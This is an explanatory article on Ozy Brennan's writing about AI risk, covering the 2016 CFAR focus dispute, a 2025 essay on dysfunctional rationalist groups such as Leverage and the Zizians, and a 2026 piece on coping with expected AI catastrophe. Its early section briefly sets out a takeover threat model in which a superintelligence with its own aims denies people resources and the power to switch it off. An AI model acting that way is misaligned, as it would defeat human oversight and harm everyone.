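# Ozy Brennan on AI risk and how the rationalist and effective altruist communities live with it

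## Who Ozy Brennan is, and their writing on AI risk before 2025

Ozy Brennan is an animal welfare researcher and science fiction author who writes the blog Thing of Things. They belong to the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, where people worried about advanced artificial intelligence well before newspapers covered it. Brennan mostly writes about other subjects, and when they write about AI catastrophe, they usually ask how believing in it affects people.

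The blog began on WordPress and moved to Substack in 2021. Gaensbauer (2022), in *EA Blog Recommendation*, recommended it to effective altruists for Brennan's range of experience. Brennan had lived in conservative parts of the United States and in the San Francisco Bay Area, had taken part in social justice movements, and had by then worked for six years as a professional researcher on wild animal welfare. They also followed the literature on development economics and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Reletter's *Thing of Things* listing shows 473 issues by mid-2026. The latest included a plea to phone senators about a farm bill, an interview about whether stories need conflict, and a post on the stages of childhood.

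The rationalist community is the social and intellectual circle that grew up around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Sequences, his blog posts on how to think more rationally. Its members meet online on the forum LessWrong, and many live in the Bay Area. Brennan writes about the community as an insider. In August 2025 they published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay on groups that went wrong, and their interviewees included exes and the father of their child's best friend.

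Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Outsiders tend to know it for malaria nets and other work on global poverty. Its members also work on animal welfare and on existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future. AI has been one of those risks from early on. Much of this is due to Yudkowsky. The EA Forum post *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation* traces even the movement's interest in other existential risks mainly to people who accepted his arguments about the far future but doubted the part about AI.

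### The argument for expecting catastrophe

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. That work includes AI research, so AGI could speed up its own improvement and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to this argument, nobody knows how to make such a system want what people want. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and that developers train them, get behaviour nobody asked for, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. A superintelligence with its own aims would have no reason to leave people the resources they live on or the power to switch it off, and people would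 lose a conflict with it. AI safety is the research, policy and support work meant to prevent this.

Brennan cites the example of AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by a team they call mostly rationalist. It describes how AI that automates AI research might produce superintelligence within a few years, and one of its two endings is human extinction. The fear had already spread beyond rationalists by then. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

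### What Brennan has said about the risk

Brennan reports these beliefs far more often than they endorse them. In the 2025 essay, Brennan writes that "many rationalists" believe AGI will arrive very soon, and that many of the same people expect extinction to follow without heroic effort. Brennan comes closest to stating their own view when defending the community's habit of acting on unusual ideas. They grant that the habit is risky but say it has had successes. Rationalists came to correct views about COVID-19 while others were still dismissing masks, and they were "some of the first people to warn about the threat of artificial intelligence". The second example is a success only if the threat is real, so it is fair to read Brennan as thinking that it is, though the passage doesn't show how large they think it is.

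In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* (2026), Brennan announced a magazine article about people who expect superintelligence soon and stay calm. In the passage they chose to quote, they note that they have another 47 years to live according to an actuarial table, and that they would be "pretty upset" to discover they had only five. The five years are hypothetical, part of an argument with an interviewee. Brennan doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI there or in the 2025 essay, and neither can be inferred from their interviewees' timelines or from their own career. Someone can think AI is the most serious problem and still do more good by helping animals, if that is where their skills lie.

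Brennan has also written about the technology itself. Their 2026 post *LLMs roleplay characters* explains the persona selection model, a theory of what happens when a company turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The raw model continues any text in the most plausible way, so it may continue a request by making up more requirements. Further training teaches it to fulfil requests truthfully and cheerfully, and to refuse some, such as requests for help with a bioweapon. According to the theory, the model learns from this training that a single character produces all of its text. Brennan rates the theory among the most important concepts for understanding the psychology of language models, and adds that nothing in the post is particularly original.

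### The 2016 dispute over CFAR

In 2016 Brennan joined an argument about AI risk that centred on whether an organisation that teaches people to think should also have a cause.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) develops techniques for clearer thinking and teaches them at workshops. It began as an offshoot of MIRI and in 2016 still shared staff and office space with it, but many supporters understood CFAR to be "cause-neutral", favouring no particular project for improving the world. On 3 December 2016, Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on people tackling existential risk, and on AI safety in particular (Salamon, 2016). She argued that poor collective thinking held such efforts back more than any shortage of people willing to endorse them. CFAR would therefore look for AI students and researchers, effective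 altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works in a field as confusing as AI safety. She called the approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates, though readers pointed out that a lower Brier score is better. The public workshops would continue, partly because CFAR still depended on the revenue.

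Brennan answered on their blog, and the post appeared on LessWrong as *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*. They asked readers to imagine a CFAR that had settled on deworming instead, which means giving children cheap tablets against intestinal worms. Effective altruists have long supported deworming, and researchers have long disagreed about the studies behind it. If knowing how to read a study were a very important rationality skill, Brennan thought it quite possible that "Deworming CFAR" would flinch away from teaching it. Or the staff might run a pilot, notice that participants came out less enthusiastic about deworming, and conclude that reading studies makes people more irrational. The staff in this example aren't lying, but they have begun to treat agreement with their cause as the sign that the teaching works. According to one commenter, Brennan also argued that, insofar as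 AI had been CFAR's goal all along, it was better to be honest about it.

Several commenters criticized the analogy. One objected that the case for deworming rests on how cheap the tablets are and has little to do with the total harm worms cause, whereas nobody has a known remedy for AI risk to hand out, so people need to think better about it. Another argued that the difference in stakes was so large that CFAR could defensibly put AI first even if it thought AI probably wasn't the biggest problem. A third thought Brennan had confused acting on a belief with holding it, since a person can give a career to AI safety while thinking there is a 10% chance that it will matter. The same commenter complained that Brennan listed costs without weighing them against benefits.

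Most of this defends the choice of cause, but Brennan's worry was about what happens to the teaching after that choice. High stakes don't answer that worry, because the staff can't use their estimate of the stakes to justify the curriculum if a slanted curriculum would protect that estimate. The point about acting on a 10% chance is a better answer, since people who stay aware of their doubts have less to defend. One commenter addressed the objection directly. CFAR meant to teach the skills people need to evaluate AI risk, the commenter wrote, so it did run a higher risk of mistaking a sound change of mind for a failure of teaching. But the commenter argued that an organisation that couldn't pass such a basic test would fail even without a conflict of interest. That seems too quick, because conflicts of interest are a large part of why capable people fail basic tests.

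The longest reply gave a reason to think that the focus might improve the teaching. The commenter reconstructed Salamon's path, marking which steps were guesswork. In this account, she set out to help the world, tried fairly mainstream kinds of altruism, worked through the numbers, and concluded that history on its default course carried a frighteningly high chance of extinction and that nobody was working on it. The problem was also too confusing for people to solve with their existing thinking skills. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong largely to produce better thinkers for it, and CFAR was a later attempt to do the same. Rationality training was thus a tool for addressing AI risk, though Salamon also sincerely valued it for itself. But CFAR had struggled to teach people to form accurate beliefs, as opposed to running their lives better. The commenter suspected the reason was that most people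 have little use for probability theory or for sifting mediocre evidence, and that the skill would develop only among people with a project that demanded it. Even so, the commenter found it "deeply sad" that CFAR was not the truly neutral organisation the world could also use.

There was little evidence on whether AI work sharpens the art. The same commenter did not know how CFAR's earlier AI workshops had turned out. One reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked about those results, and another asked whether the people CFAR trained really were in an unusually good position to help the world.

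Salamon herself discussed cause neutrality on 12 December, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She proposed keeping some of what people had valued in it. CFAR would give participants all the information they would want from their own standpoint, even where the staff thought it misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their views. It would not use methods that became less effective once participants understood them. She also admitted that she had "goofed" with two colleagues, Julia and Val, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation.

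A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of CFAR's first courses, was not persuaded and expected to stop donating. Like Brennan, the lawyer argued that staff who work and socialise almost entirely with people worried about AI will be tempted to discover only the methods of reasoning that support the worry. The lawyer added that a teacher of AI researchers could go wrong for years without anyone noticing, because no layperson can tell whether AI risk has gone down, whereas anyone can check the planet's average temperature to see how the fight against global warming is going. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to give half its seminars to AI but objected to giving it all of them. Supporters of a full focus on AI replied that people who know everyone around them is committed to AI safety can make plans that rely on one another, and that a publicly neutral CFAR could not offer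 them that. Other readers wanted two organisations, much as the funder Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Readers had mixed reactions to CFAR's openness about its focus on AI safety. Some were relieved. Another, who had long suspected CFAR of bias, now refused to give it "even 1 cent" but promised more than before to any neutral successor. One reply to *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* came from a person who had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. So CFAR's neutral image had been attracting people who would have avoided an AI safety organisation, and they were entitled to know. The aim was not entirely new. A commenter on Brennan's post remembered CFAR staff at a 2014 EA conference describing a plan to bring together rational, altruistic and competent people in the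 hope that they would pick up these qualities from one another. Openness is an improvement because it lets participants allow for CFAR's bias in what they hear. It does little about the danger Brennan described, because they can't do the same for lessons CFAR never taught them.

Zolayvar (2016) opened the change to debate in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. On 16 December, Salamon wrote on the same page that the organisation ought to stand for "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She found the position hard to put into words and asked for help in saying it clearly. Brennan's 2025 account of CFAR is kinder than the deworming story. It describes an organisation that tried its techniques on outside volunteers and kept the ones that seemed to leave participants happier and better off. That is a real check, though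 a technique can make people happier without making them more accurate about AI.

### How much weight AI should get

Brennan's posts for effective altruists hint at how AI compares with other causes but don't rank them. None of the five that Gaensbauer recommended in 2022 has AI in its title; one is about books on global poverty and another is about the suffering of animals. "The Best Product of the EA Movement Is the EA Movement" has the subtitle "Cause X, the hinge of history, and empiricism". Cause X is the movement's name for a problem that may matter more than any it has found so far. The hinge of history is the idea that people alive now have unusual influence over the future. People who put AI first often hold this idea. If the movement is its own best product, some of its value lies in causes nobody has picked yet, which would be a reason not to focus only on AI. *Effective altruism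 as global catastrophe mitigation* raises a similar worry. It says that existential risk, global poverty and animal rights all matter, but that a list made up of poverty and the "pet issues" of successful recruiters will have blind spots, most obviously politics.

The subtitle of "Career Advice for the Everyday Effective Altruist", "Some ideas for normal people", sets it apart from advice for aspiring AI researchers. Another post on the list distinguishes "dedicates", who give their lives over to doing good, from everyone else in the movement. Brennan wants both kinds of people, partly because those who care about several things still do an enormous amount of good. A malaria net works just as well if its buyer also gives to cancer research. Brennan also thinks that if the whole movement turned out to be wrongheaded, people with other things in their lives would find it easier to admit, which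 is close to the reasoning behind Deworming CFAR.

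## The 2025 essay on AI fears and dysfunctional rationalist groups

In 2016 Brennan worried that a cause could distort what an organisation teaches. Their 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, is about groups that had gone much further wrong. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups in or near the rationalist community, and also spoke to people who knew the community in its early days. Brennan had personal ties to several interviewees, some of them former clients, and thinks this made people who are often hostile to outsiders more honest than usual. Despite the title, Brennan mostly calls the groups "dysfunctional", to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult.

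### The groups

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 as an independent research organisation with the very broad aim of improving the world. Its researchers lived together and spent long hours examining their own and one another's minds, and some came to fear demons. Almost all of them left when Anders restructured the organisation in 2019, according to Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*.

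Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a metaphysical system based on the roleplaying game Mage: the Ascension. Brennan calls its leader, Brent Dill, an alleged rapist. Benton House was the first rationalist group house, intended to recruit talented young rationalists. By the accounts Brennan collected, it went well.

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. Reporters have linked them to six deaths. Two of the dead were members of the group. One died during a 2022 attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and the other died in a shootout with border agents in Vermont in January 2025. The other four were Lind, the border agent David Maland, and the parents of another member. Lind was killed three days before the shootout, according to WHYY's *A Delco native led cultlike ‘Zizian’ group tied to killing*. Teresa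 Youngblut pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland, WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reported, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In early 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that murder trials were still pending in California and a case was still open in Pennsylvania. Brennan states as fact that the Zizians stabbed their landlord, but the people charged with it had not yet stood trial.

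### How fear of AI can lead people into such groups

Brennan begins with what the Sequences seem to promise. A reader can come away thinking that learning an art of better thinking will solve their problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. Some arrive hoping that an authority they can trust will perfect them and then assign them a role in the plan. Instead they find a lot of ordinary people whose mental techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. The promise appeals most to people in serious trouble, and most members of the dysfunctional groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work, or barely able to pay for a bed in the Bay Area. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to end up in these groups.

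Fear of AI makes the disappointment much more urgent. If extinction may be a few years away, it is hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. Plenty of people hold alarming beliefs and go to work as usual, but rationalists find this harder because they admire taking ideas seriously, which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. Someone who expects extinction and keeps training as a notary can feel that they are failing at rationality as well as letting the world down.

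But many people don't have the skills for technical AI safety research or AI policy, and the newcomers in the worst situations are the least likely to have them. So they join any project that looks as if it might help. Brennan says the lucky ones are rejected repeatedly or move between small grants and badly run nonprofits, while the unlucky ones get drawn into a dysfunctional group. Rationalists also prize agency, which means pursuing one's goals by unusual or rule-breaking means if necessary. To someone who values this, a project with odd methods and no track record can look bold when it should look worrying.

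Others try to repair themselves. A person who believes that their ADHD, trauma or procrastination is stopping them from preventing human extinction will do almost anything to get rid of it. Brennan thinks this is why many people keep having the long, tense conversations about psychology described throughout the essay. Someone in or close to one of the dysfunctional groups described ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip was a sign that a person intended to let down their comrades.

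Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, puts no limit on what people may sacrifice for such repairs. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that any amount of time, money and emotional energy they spent on his depression was therefore worthwhile. His argument didn't mention AI, but the same reasoning has the largest possible stakes when applied to AI. If everyone's future is at stake, even a tiny chance of helping outweighs anything one person could suffer. Several interviewees named consequentialism as one of the riskier ideas to take seriously.

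The same stakes distort people's sense of scale. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the story gives every action great meaning, which is empowering but can easily make people obsess over whether they are bad. Small things come to seem very big, and big things seem no bigger than small ones, so a gunfight with the police feels no more unusual than an argument about who washed the dishes. Anna Salamon of CFAR had a similar impression of LaSota's circle. She told the New York Times that they came hoping to be main characters, found that they weren't, and decided to be the main characters anyway (quoted in Leslie 2025, *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*). Actual work on AI safety does little to satisfy this wish because much of it is paperwork and small changes to code, whereas a vague project with no deadlines lets people keep feeling heroic.

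By then a member may have nobody outside the group to consult. Leverage researchers often got their work, therapy, friends, partners, meals and housing from Leverage. Brennan thinks this began as thrift and kindness, but some people were helpless when they left. Research groups kept their findings secret from one another, so the saner ones couldn't act as a check on the rest. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse by making Leverage members justify their employer at every party, until those members stopped going. Dill deliberately influenced whom objectors heard from. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others to discuss it with him. If three told him he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed to talk to the objector.

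Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, explained to Brennan why a community of sceptics is open to this. Rationalists believe that society does some very bad things, such as developing self-improving AI, and that trusting the experts is a poor way to find the truth. They conclude that they should work things out for themselves, but some aren't smart enough to do it well. Others notice that they can't and look for someone who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," Taylor said. Brennan points out that many effective altruists also defer to senior members, and the worst result is some badly thought-out opinions about charities. The danger comes when people act boldly on a conclusion that neither they nor anyone outside the group has checked.

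### Why Benton House turned out well

Mike Blume came to Benton House depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he believed in the cause completely. He remembered waking up tired and telling himself that "the lightcone", rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. So a vulnerable person can believe the future depends on them and still end up better off. Brennan credits the house with helping Blume turn his idealism into skills.

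Brennan finds the same contrast in people's descriptions of their days. Residents of basically functional groups learned to drive, got programming jobs, helped someone immigrate and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as the one incubating a cryptocurrency called Reserve, did better than those that spent their time on marathon psychological sessions. Brennan argues that people either achieve a practical goal or fail, and the failures correct their beliefs. Conversations about the group's own feelings have no such test, and five hours of them can make a trivial conflict seem momentous and unsolvable.

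This is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way. People who are coping can hold down a job and finish a project, and a group that is already falling apart has more feelings to discuss. Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp, is also a difficult case, because Brennan lists building a giant dome at Burning Man among the healthy kinds of activity. One member, stuck for years in a dead-end job, ran the camp's build team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day and discovered that he was good at it. His experience fits Brennan's explanation well, but the building work didn't protect other members from Dill, and Brennan says the camp would have been fine without him.

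Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences in the same organisation, largely depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. One interviewee thought that the early community had been better at giving struggling newcomers that security, and that its members "pulled the ladder up" once they had become functional. Brennan isn't sure, since some people fared badly in the early community and the present one still supports many.

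### How much AI explains

Brennan blames the two most notorious cases on beliefs about subjects other than AI. They trace the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, under which the group should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning is that nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back, so a reputation for fighting back prevents threats. The policy fails badly against police officers, who don't give up when a suspect escalates. AI was still part of the background. AP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) lists it with veganism and gender identity among the subjects of the radical beliefs that drew the members together, and LaSota had debated AI safety on LessWrong. Researchers at MIRI also studied decision theory as part of their work on AI. But a person could accept the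 rule about threats without expecting AGI this century.

Leverage's story has even less to do with AI. According to Anders's Connection Theory, people act to achieve a set of basic goals, so changing the beliefs behind a behaviour would change the behaviour. Researchers drew diagrams of their beliefs and actions, which they called charting, and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Brennan gives the example of someone who reports not loving their partner and ends the relationship over a passing irritation. When the theory proved incomplete, the researchers turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They began to think that mental processes could pass between people through subconscious signals, and called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Rival factions eventually fought one another with occult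 rituals.

Leverage recruits could choose to work on AI, but Laurenson reports that most of the researchers ruled it out early because they concluded that nobody could pursue it safely. Anders had told an early funder that the main obstacle to solving the world's most entrenched problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Laurenson is close to her subject. She explains in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that several of her friends worked there, and that she withdrew the article from New York Magazine because she felt any version it ran would be subtly hostile to them. However, professional fact-checkers reviewed the article, and the early decision on AI doesn't make Leverage look either good or bad. The researchers still wanted to work harder and remove whatever was stopping them from changing the world. It seems that a vast mission and a sense of personal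 inadequacy can produce the marathon sessions even among people who aren't working on AI.

Taylor's own history is a better case for blaming AI. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes how people around her, including the leaders of both organisations, came to expect AGI sooner. MIRI grew secretive, and researchers were not even supposed to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive because they thought discussing the question might hasten it. She came to feel that it was uniquely her job to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI's goals match people's. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, to which psychedelics also contributed, and believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She asks whether this was so surprising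 after people had encouraged her for more than a year to consider that a blog post could do that kind of damage.

A psychiatrist who commented on Taylor's post gave a different explanation, that most of the psychotic breaks she described involved either the Zizians or the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. The commenter accused Vassar's circle of making people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and urging them to take drugs. The commenter had no hard evidence for some of this, although Taylor does say that she was collaborating with Vassar at the time. Even on the commenter's account, a shared worry about AI had brought these people together. Taylor's case also complicates Brennan's explanation. Brennan describes people who suffer because they can't get work in AI safety, but Taylor had such work and still suffered from the high stakes and secrecy.

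### Beliefs or coercion

Brennan also makes a larger claim, which doesn't depend on AI. Many academics who study abusive groups treat the members' beliefs as secondary. They think threats, lost sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader drive the abuse, and the doctrine rationalises it. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted this was wrong about them. They agreed that isolation had made things worse, but said the beliefs were the core of the problem.

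Brennan's best evidence is Maximilian Snyder, who is charged with killing Lind to stop him from testifying. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, so it is hard to see how anyone could have deprived him of sleep or cut him off from his friends. The Zizians had also argued seriously for their decision theory long before the violence. Leslie, who responded within a week of publication, agrees with Brennan and compares the case to the siege at Waco. Negotiations there broke down partly because the FBI couldn't quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world. The comparison is a good reason to take people's stated beliefs literally, but it is weaker evidence that the beliefs came first, because a coerced person can also be sincere.

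The academics could point to plenty at Leverage. Laurenson reports that many people lived in buildings that the leadership controlled, and that some foreigners' visas depended on their jobs. A recruit who heard screaming through the walls learned that this was a standard outcome of the psychology programme. Leverage warned candidates about side effects including severe depression and paranoia, and staff watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" more than once to make sure they weren't starting one. These precautions make it harder to blame everything on one man's scheming, and Brennan's interviewees from Leverage said there was no single wrongdoer. Trainers who broke people down in six-hour sessions had panic attacks from their own sessions. The theory of psychology probably persuaded people that the sessions were worth enduring, and the living arrangements probably made it hard to stop.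 Former members of a community that prizes ideas may also be quick to blame ideas, and ten interviews can't correct for that.

### What ten interviews can show

One interviewee suggested that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting, since a murder with an elaborate philosophical justification gets more attention than an ordinary one. Brennan reports this view at the start of their conclusion but doesn't say whether it is right. Taylor made a related point in 2021, writing that ordinary companies often do serious psychological harm and that San Francisco's startups regularly produce cult-like structures.

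Leslie goes further, arguing that founders and cult leaders share a vivid faith in things that don't exist yet and an indifference to ridicule. He thinks many technology executives hold an essentially religious idea of AGI. His main historical example is Jack Parsons, a pioneer of American rocketry who performed occult rituals in California in the 1940s. Leslie presents Parsons as a forerunner of today's believers, but Parsons had never heard of AGI, so his example also suggests that people can mix engineering and magic without believing in AGI.

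Brennan's interviews can't show whether rationalists are unusual. Brennan picked most of the groups because they had gone wrong, and had no matched sample of other young idealists with money troubles but no interest in AI. They count perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm, but there is no total number of rationalist groups to compare this with. The evidence on the Zizians is weaker, because the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls their own account of it speculative. The interviews do describe in detail how people inside these groups got from one step to the next, which a survey would probably have missed. They show that fear of AI can push someone towards a harmful group, but not how often it does.

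### What Brennan recommends

Some of the advice applies to any intense group. Brennan tells people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. If a friend's group is going bad, Brennan suggests having normal conversations with the friend without making them defend the group.

Brennan's first piece of advice about AI is that rationalists should give newcomers realistic expectations about whether they will ever work in AI safety, and stop acting as if people who can't are uncool or have pointless lives. Realistic expectations might discourage a few people who would have succeeded. But the current approach also wastes talent, and someone like Blume, who has an ordinary job and donates regularly, contributes more than he would have after five years of rejections.

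Brennan also advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it gets, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. The case for expecting AI catastrophe is also a fairly long argument, so the rule ought to lower people's confidence in it too. They needn't dismiss the danger, since a one-in-three chance of extinction would justify an enormous amount of work, but there would still be a two-in-three chance that the world will go on needing other work, such as nursing.

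Lower confidence won't restrain a determined consequentialist, however. When the whole human future is at stake, they can still justify almost anything after cutting the probability from 90% to 33%. Brennan's last suggestion addresses this by asking rationalists to consider talking about ethical injunctions, which are rules against doing certain things, such as murder, even when one has a really good argument for doing them. A person who keeps such a rule doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument before rejecting it.

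## The 2026 article on people who expect AI catastrophe and stay calm

The people who fared worst in Brennan's 2025 essay were desperate to help prevent a catastrophe. In 2026, Brennan interviewed people who also expect superintelligence soon but are, in Brennan's word, "chill" about it. The article appeared in Asterisk's fourteenth issue, which is about risk. In the issue's introduction, *Risk-Adjusted Return*, the editors call Brennan "our resident rat-whisperer" ("rat" is short for rationalist) and ask what helps these people stay sane.

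### How the interviewees cope

Matthew Gray is on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds community among people worried about existential risk. He has multiple sclerosis, and in a passage from Ozy Brennan's announcement of the article, he counts it as the second of his three terminal conditions, after ageing and before AI. He doesn't worry much about getting sicker because "I'm pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Before that, he didn't worry much about old age because he expected multiple sclerosis to kill him first. He is joking, but he is right that a person dies only once, so a new threat partly replaces the old ones instead of adding to them.

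Several other interviewees appear in *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a post on the blog Velcro City that quotes the article at length to attack it. Ben Woden, operations manager at a fellowship programme for aspiring AI researchers, said that if people were going to die he would much prefer "to die fighting". He explained that he meant carrying on with his job, not bombing a data centre.

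Duncan Sabien would rather die having had fun on a trampoline than after crying to the "Moonlight Sonata" on repeat. He imagines choosing between universes in which he dies, and picks the one he likes most. The argument is sound up to a point, because if grief does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, it just makes the remaining years worse. But people can't simply choose their moods, so the argument probably helps most if they weren't already overwhelmed.

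Another interviewee, Duleba, tells people to notice how good ordinary life already is, with its hot showers, delicious food and escape rooms. Dave Kasten, who leads policy work at Palisade Research, recommends opening the good whiskey and the good wine. Duleba used to be careful with money but has stopped, saying that after years of thrift, "I now have money to not be careful with". One interviewee is more cautious and wants "options in any future" more than riches in a cyberpunk one.

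The Asterisk editors write that some people also stay sane by trying to make better predictions about AI. The same issue has a debate on how soon AI could keep itself running without human labour. According to the editors, Ajeya Cotra thinks fully automated supply chains for AI are likely within a decade, and Timothy B. Lee is sceptical. The answer matters to someone who fears extinction, because an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive. Forecasting is a riskier way of coping than Sabien's, though, because a more accurate forecast may be bleaker.

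### Five years or forty-seven

Brennan pushed back against Gray's view by comparing the 47 years that an actuarial table gives them with five. The interviewees thought this naive. Even without AI, Brennan could have been hit by a car, got cancer, or died in a nuclear war between Russia and the United States. Brennan had never been sure of those 47 years and had been coping with that uncertainty all along. Brennan grants that the probabilities still matter, and that certain death in five years is worse than a 50% chance of missing the full 47. But from this perspective, AI risk is "a significantly worse version" of a problem that everyone already has.

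A simplified example shows how much worse. Suppose that a catastrophe would come in exactly five years if it came at all, and that Brennan would otherwise live exactly 47 more years. If the catastrophe is certain, they have five years left. If the chance is one in two, they have 26 years on average (half of 5 plus half of 47). If it is one in ten, the average is about 43. An even chance of catastrophe therefore shortens their expected life by 21 years, and certainty shortens it by 42.

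The interviewees' examples don't make these losses any smaller. The 47 years are an average over people who die young and people who live past ninety, so they already account for car crashes and cancer. Nuclear war is a better example, because actuaries work from recent deaths and can't have counted it. The interviewees' main point still holds, though, because it is about familiarity. Brennan has always had to make plans, love people and enjoy things without knowing how long any of it would last, and can go on doing so.

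How much comfort this gives depends on how a person has coped with mortality so far. Many people cope mostly by not thinking about it, which is easy when they are very unlikely to die in the next five years and much harder when they think the chance is one in two. Gray was already living with a serious diagnosis when he came to see AI as another threat to his life, so he may be drawing on experience that a healthy thirty-year-old doesn't have.

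### When everyone dies at once

The comparison with ordinary death also leaves out the loss of everyone else. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is about the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything and everyone one values within a decade or two. Its writer had given gentler advice in 2022, such as not acting rashly and being patient about helping. The writer still stood by that advice but no longer thought it was a full answer.

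A ninety-year-old woman might have about five years left. A catastrophe in five years would be almost no loss to her by the calculation above, yet she could reasonably find it far more terrible than her own death, because her grandchildren would die too. Most people who make peace with dying do so assuming that other people will live on.

A reader of Brennan's announcement objected that work seemed "a bit pointless" given the prospect of an AI that consumed everything people had made. The reader had particular problems to solve and a backlog of results to write up, and took comfort in thinking that people would remember the work afterwards. Such an AI would take that comfort away.

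Woden has the best reply to this among the interviewees. He thinks that everyone dying would be bad mostly because people couldn't do good things any more, so they shouldn't let the fear of death stop them from doing good things now. Similarly, when he goes to the Damnation Festival, he sometimes thinks it may be the last one ever and is glad he was there. The reply works well for a concert, which is over that night whatever happens later, but less well for research, because much of a result's value comes from what people later do with it. The reader can still enjoy solving the problems, but that was only part of the reason for writing them up.

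Parents have a related difficulty. *feelings about the end of the world* describes someone who finds ordinary decisions hard because they can no longer picture the options. People used to know roughly what being a parent would involve at each stage of a child's life, but this person doesn't. A parent dying of cancer can at least imagine the child growing up. For someone who expects superintelligence, even survival may lead to a world they can't picture, and people's long experience of facing death is little help with that.

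### Money, daily life and sincerity

Another reader asked Brennan whether the interviewees really believed what they said about the future, since the changes they had made to their lives seemed mundane. This reader would want to do something more creative or wild if the world were ending, and suspected that many people in the community feel strong social pressure to say, and to tell themselves, that they have short timelines. The reader also suggested reasons why people who do believe it might still live ordinary lives. They may feel that they don't have permission to behave strangely when nobody else is doing so. They aren't certain about the outcome, and a wild choice could harm them badly if the world survives. Or holidays and childcare may be the best things there are.

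The modest changes Duleba describes are about what a person with serious but uncertain fears ought to make. Someone sure of dying within five years would have no reason to save for retirement, because the money is useful only to people who live to retire. Someone who sees a 10% chance of dying before then should expect each saved dollar to do nine-tenths as much good, and should save nearly as much as everyone else. At 50%, each dollar does half as much good, but it would still be foolish to halve one's savings without further thought, because decades of poverty are much worse than a few years of spending less.

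In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they aren't paying into 401(k)s, the American workplace retirement accounts. They admit that this is weak evidence of their beliefs, because their other money would keep them comfortable even if the world lasted into their old age. Better evidence is that Soares left the technology industry in 2014 to work on AI risk for a third of his previous salary. He gave up that income for work that would have been a waste of his time if he hadn't believed in the danger.

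*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* describes how employees of the RAND Corporation, which did nuclear planning for the United States, famously left their retirement accounts empty because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. The post's writer thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close some Cold War crises came to disaster. But the writer advises people against changing their lives radically over a small but real risk unless they can affect it, and notes that people who expected Judgment Day often made decisions that were poor even given their own beliefs.

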